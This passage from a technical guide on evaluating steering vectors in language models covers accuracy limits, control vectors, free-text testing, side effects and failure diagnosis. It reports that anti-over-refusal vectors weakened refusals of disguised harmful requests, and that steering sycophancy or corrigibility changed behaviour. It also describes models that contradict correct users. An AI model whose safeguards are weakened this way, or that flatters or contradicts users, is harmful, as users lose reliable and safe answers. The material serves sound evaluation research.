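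Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each limit. A nonzero choice survived if, on new questions, it still clearly affected the behaviour and met the limit on all three tests.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with α = 0 | Cases with steering | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
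| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

These survival rates exclude the cases where Raj's procedure resulted in no steering. With the 1-point limit, the procedure produced a usable vector in only 16% of all 56 cases.

At that limit, the effect on behaviour held in 23 of the 24 steered cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost accuracy. Across the 109 different interventions that Raj selected, the average shift in the intended direction was nearly the same on the tuning questions (12.5 points) as on the final ones (12.4). The limit on side effects is therefore the part of a result that most needs confirming on new data.

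The low survival rate at 1 point may be partly due to sample size. With 1,172 to 1,500 questions in each final accuracy test, the interval can extend beyond a 1-point loss even if steering does no harm. The coding team has the same problem with its 100 out-of-scope questions. If the team applied Raj's rule to the strength table, even 6 unwanted answers would be too many, and only the unsteered model would meet the 10% limit.

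Survival rates also differed between models. At the 1-point limit, four of Mistral's five steered cases survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the highest (12 of 14). A strength that works on one model is therefore a poor guide to the strength another needs, and the coding team will have to repeat its tuning if it changes models.

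### Whether the direction of the vector matters

Adding almost any large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance might change the score by itself. To rule this out, Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three kinds of control:

| Control | How Raj made it | Cases where the real vector beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | A random direction, with the length of the real vector | 96% |
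| Shuffled labels | The same pairs, with the positive and negative texts swapped at random in about half of them | 72% |
| Same disturbance | A random direction, scaled to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector | 84% |

Each intervention had 20 controls of each kind, and "nearly all" means that the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls. On average, the real vectors moved behaviour by 12.4 points and the controls moved it by less than half a point. The direction clearly matters, although the real vectors outperformed the shuffled-label controls less often, in only 53% of cases on Llama 3.1.

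In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) offer an explanation for results like this. They made 320 shuffled versions of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A quarter of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, so they were not neutral controls. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it.

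As an extreme example, suppose the difference in every pair is exactly (2, 0). Swapping the labels in some pairs at random gives a mix of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), whose average is usually close to zero but not exactly zero. If 80 of 150 pairs keep their labels and 70 are swapped, the average is (0.13, 0). This is much shorter than the real vector but points the same way, so rescaling it to the original length gives back (2, 0).

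Luo and colleagues found that the typical cosine, ignoring its sign, is roughly

A = typical length of the part of a pair's difference that lies along v / typical length of the whole difference

They predicted 0.61 for their main vector and measured 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because it shortens the shuffled vector without systematically changing its direction. When the pairs agree closely, A is large and shuffling is a worse control. The coding team can still use the shuffled vectors it kept, but should report each one's cosine with the real vector next to its score.

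Purely random directions avoid this problem because they are nearly at right angles to the real vector. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, they still produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average. In Raj's study, random directions had almost no average effect, perhaps because he averaged over steering in both directions, which would largely cancel any disturbance that always pushes the score the same way.

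A vector that outperforms random directions isn't necessarily the only one that works. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. Suppose the coding team gets 20 full successes on its held-out questions without steering, 43 with the real vector, and 19, 22 and 25 with three random vectors. The team can then say that its vector's direction matters, but not that it has found the model's representation of working code.

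### From multiple choice to free answers

Most of the results above come from questions with two fixed answers, but users read answers that the model writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed early on that a steered model can respond differently in these two settings. They added Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector to Llama 2 and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "yes" when the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options, but when the same request came without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

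Pres and colleagues therefore recommended testing a vector in the setting where people will use it and comparing the results with those of the unsteered model. They also recommended using measures that allow comparison across behaviours and looking at the probabilities behind the text. In one test, the model still recommended the patient option when steered with a vector for short-sightedness. But at the word that decided the recommendation, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another run could easily have recommended the immediate option. The coding team can deal with this by generating five answers to each question instead of one.

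Their own measure was how likely the model was to write each of a set of prewritten answers, with and without steering. Some answers showed the behaviour and others opposed it. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds less likely, so it suppressed the opposite behaviour without promoting the target. A coding vector could likewise reduce the number of answers that open with an explanation without producing more that open with code, if the model asked the user a question instead. Counting both kinds of opening would reveal this.

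Pres and colleagues used one model, 50 prompts per dataset and answers written by GPT-4. Raj has since tested vectors on answers that the steered models wrote themselves. He gave each of the four models 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, at the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit. A judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4 without being told whether it came from a steered model.

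| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. Hallucination rose slightly in both directions, possibly because steering made the answers worse overall. Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the smaller differences in particular need caution.

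On Llama 3.1, subtracting the refusal vector caused endless answers on 7 of 24 prompts, and adding the hallucination vector caused them on 5. Raj left all three answers to these prompts out of the averages, so that the averages being compared covered the same prompts. The coding team should count an endless answer as a failure, because the user would get no usable result.

Multiple-choice results can also be worse than results from written answers. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who stated the fact correctly and once with a user who got it wrong. On one measure based on answer probabilities, Qwen corrected mistaken users more strongly without doing worse for users who were right. DeepSeek did not do so on either measure. But in written answers rated by three people, DeepSeek stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 points more often, while Qwen improved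 by less than 2 points. A judging model agreed too poorly with the raters to replace them.

### What else the vector changed

The same study shows why a team needs prompts on which the behaviour would be wrong. After steering, the model corrected mistaken users more strongly in all four combinations of model and measure. But in three of them it also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that steering had partly taught it to contradict people. Tests with only mistaken users would have missed this. In the coding example, the out-of-scope questions serve the same purpose as the prompts from users who were right.

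Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this property specificity, meaning that a vector changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. They divide it into three kinds, and the coding team can write a test for each:

| Kind | What should stay the same | Test for the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Maths problems, general knowledge and ordinary conversation |
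| Control | Behaviours close to the target | "Why" questions, requests for no code, and requests the model refuses |
| Robust | The same nearby behaviours on unusual prompts | "Why" questions with long pasted programs, late turns of a conversation, and other languages |

The researchers tested this on vectors meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Most of the methods worked on all four models. Unrelated abilities mostly stayed the same, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But they became less reliable at refusing disguised harmful requests, a change that ordinary safety tests would have missed. This happened even when the researchers had used examples of proper refusals to build the vector.

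A vector towards "give the code" could make refusals less likely, even though the coding team isn't trying to change them. The team's specification lists refusals among the things that must stay the same, so the team includes both plain and disguised harmful requests in its test. It stores the model's answers to these requests securely and doesn't run any code they contain.

Raj's results show that protecting some abilities doesn't protect others. Under the 3-point limit on the three multiple-choice tests, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose by 6.63%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one vector. Still, a ten-point loss would matter to someone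 asking for code that does calculations.

Raj steered one behaviour and measured another to test whether comparing vectors alone could predict such side effects. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to affect each other's behaviours in the same direction, but the correlation was only 0.29, and the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect.

Stronger steering usually has more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 15 measures covering steering success, language quality, abilities, safety and reliability. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. A few weak interventions slightly improved other scores, so not every side effect is harmful.

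They also built vectors in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector raised the target behaviour's score by 0.31 points out of 2, both on English prompts and on the others. But the loss of relevance to the user's request rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A team that measured only the target behaviour would have concluded that the vector worked as well in the other languages as in English.

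The target effect can also weaken on new topics. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested each on the other topic. Vectors that clearly worked on their own topic typically kept less than half their effect on the other. The coding team should therefore report its results separately for Python, JavaScript and shell commands, because a vector that works only for the most common language could still have a good average.

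### Finding the cause of a failure

When the final test fails, the team has to decide whether to change the wording, the pairs, the strength or the scope. Comparing several strengths helps distinguish a fault in the pairs from too much steering. In the strength table, 87% of the right-form answers passed the test at α = 1 but only 48% at α = 3, so excessive strength probably broke the code. If the share had already fallen to 50% at α = 1, the team should have suspected that its pairs taught the model to open a code block whether or not the code worked.

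Over-steering often has recognisable signs. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. At strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering, such as cheerful events in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated more steering before this happened. The threshold of 2 applies only to those vectors. In code, the equivalent signs would be calls to functions that don't exist, followed by repetition of the same snippet.

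A symptom can have more than one cause, so the table gives a check to make before repairing anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about whether steered answers pass | Wording | Which words in the specification each judge relied on |
| Answers pass, but programmers still can't use them | Wording | Whether the specification or the task test leaves out something the programmers need |
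| Code comes first but often fails, even at low strength | Pairs | Whether the vector prefers a broken fragment in a code block to working code in plain text |
| Answers also change in tone, length or programming language | Pairs | Whether the positive and negative texts differ in the same way |
| Random vectors do about as well as the real one | Pairs | Whether the pair differences agree, and whether another layer works better |
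| Nothing changes at low strength, but success rises as α increases | Strength too low | Higher values of α on the tuning questions |
| The model invents functions, repeats itself or never stops, but only at high strength | Strength too high | Lower values of α on the tuning questions |
| In-scope answers are good, but "why" questions get code | Scope | Whether a switch can leave the vector off for those prompts |
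| The vector works for Python but not for shell commands | Pairs or scope | Whether the pairs include enough shell commands, or the team should narrow the scope |
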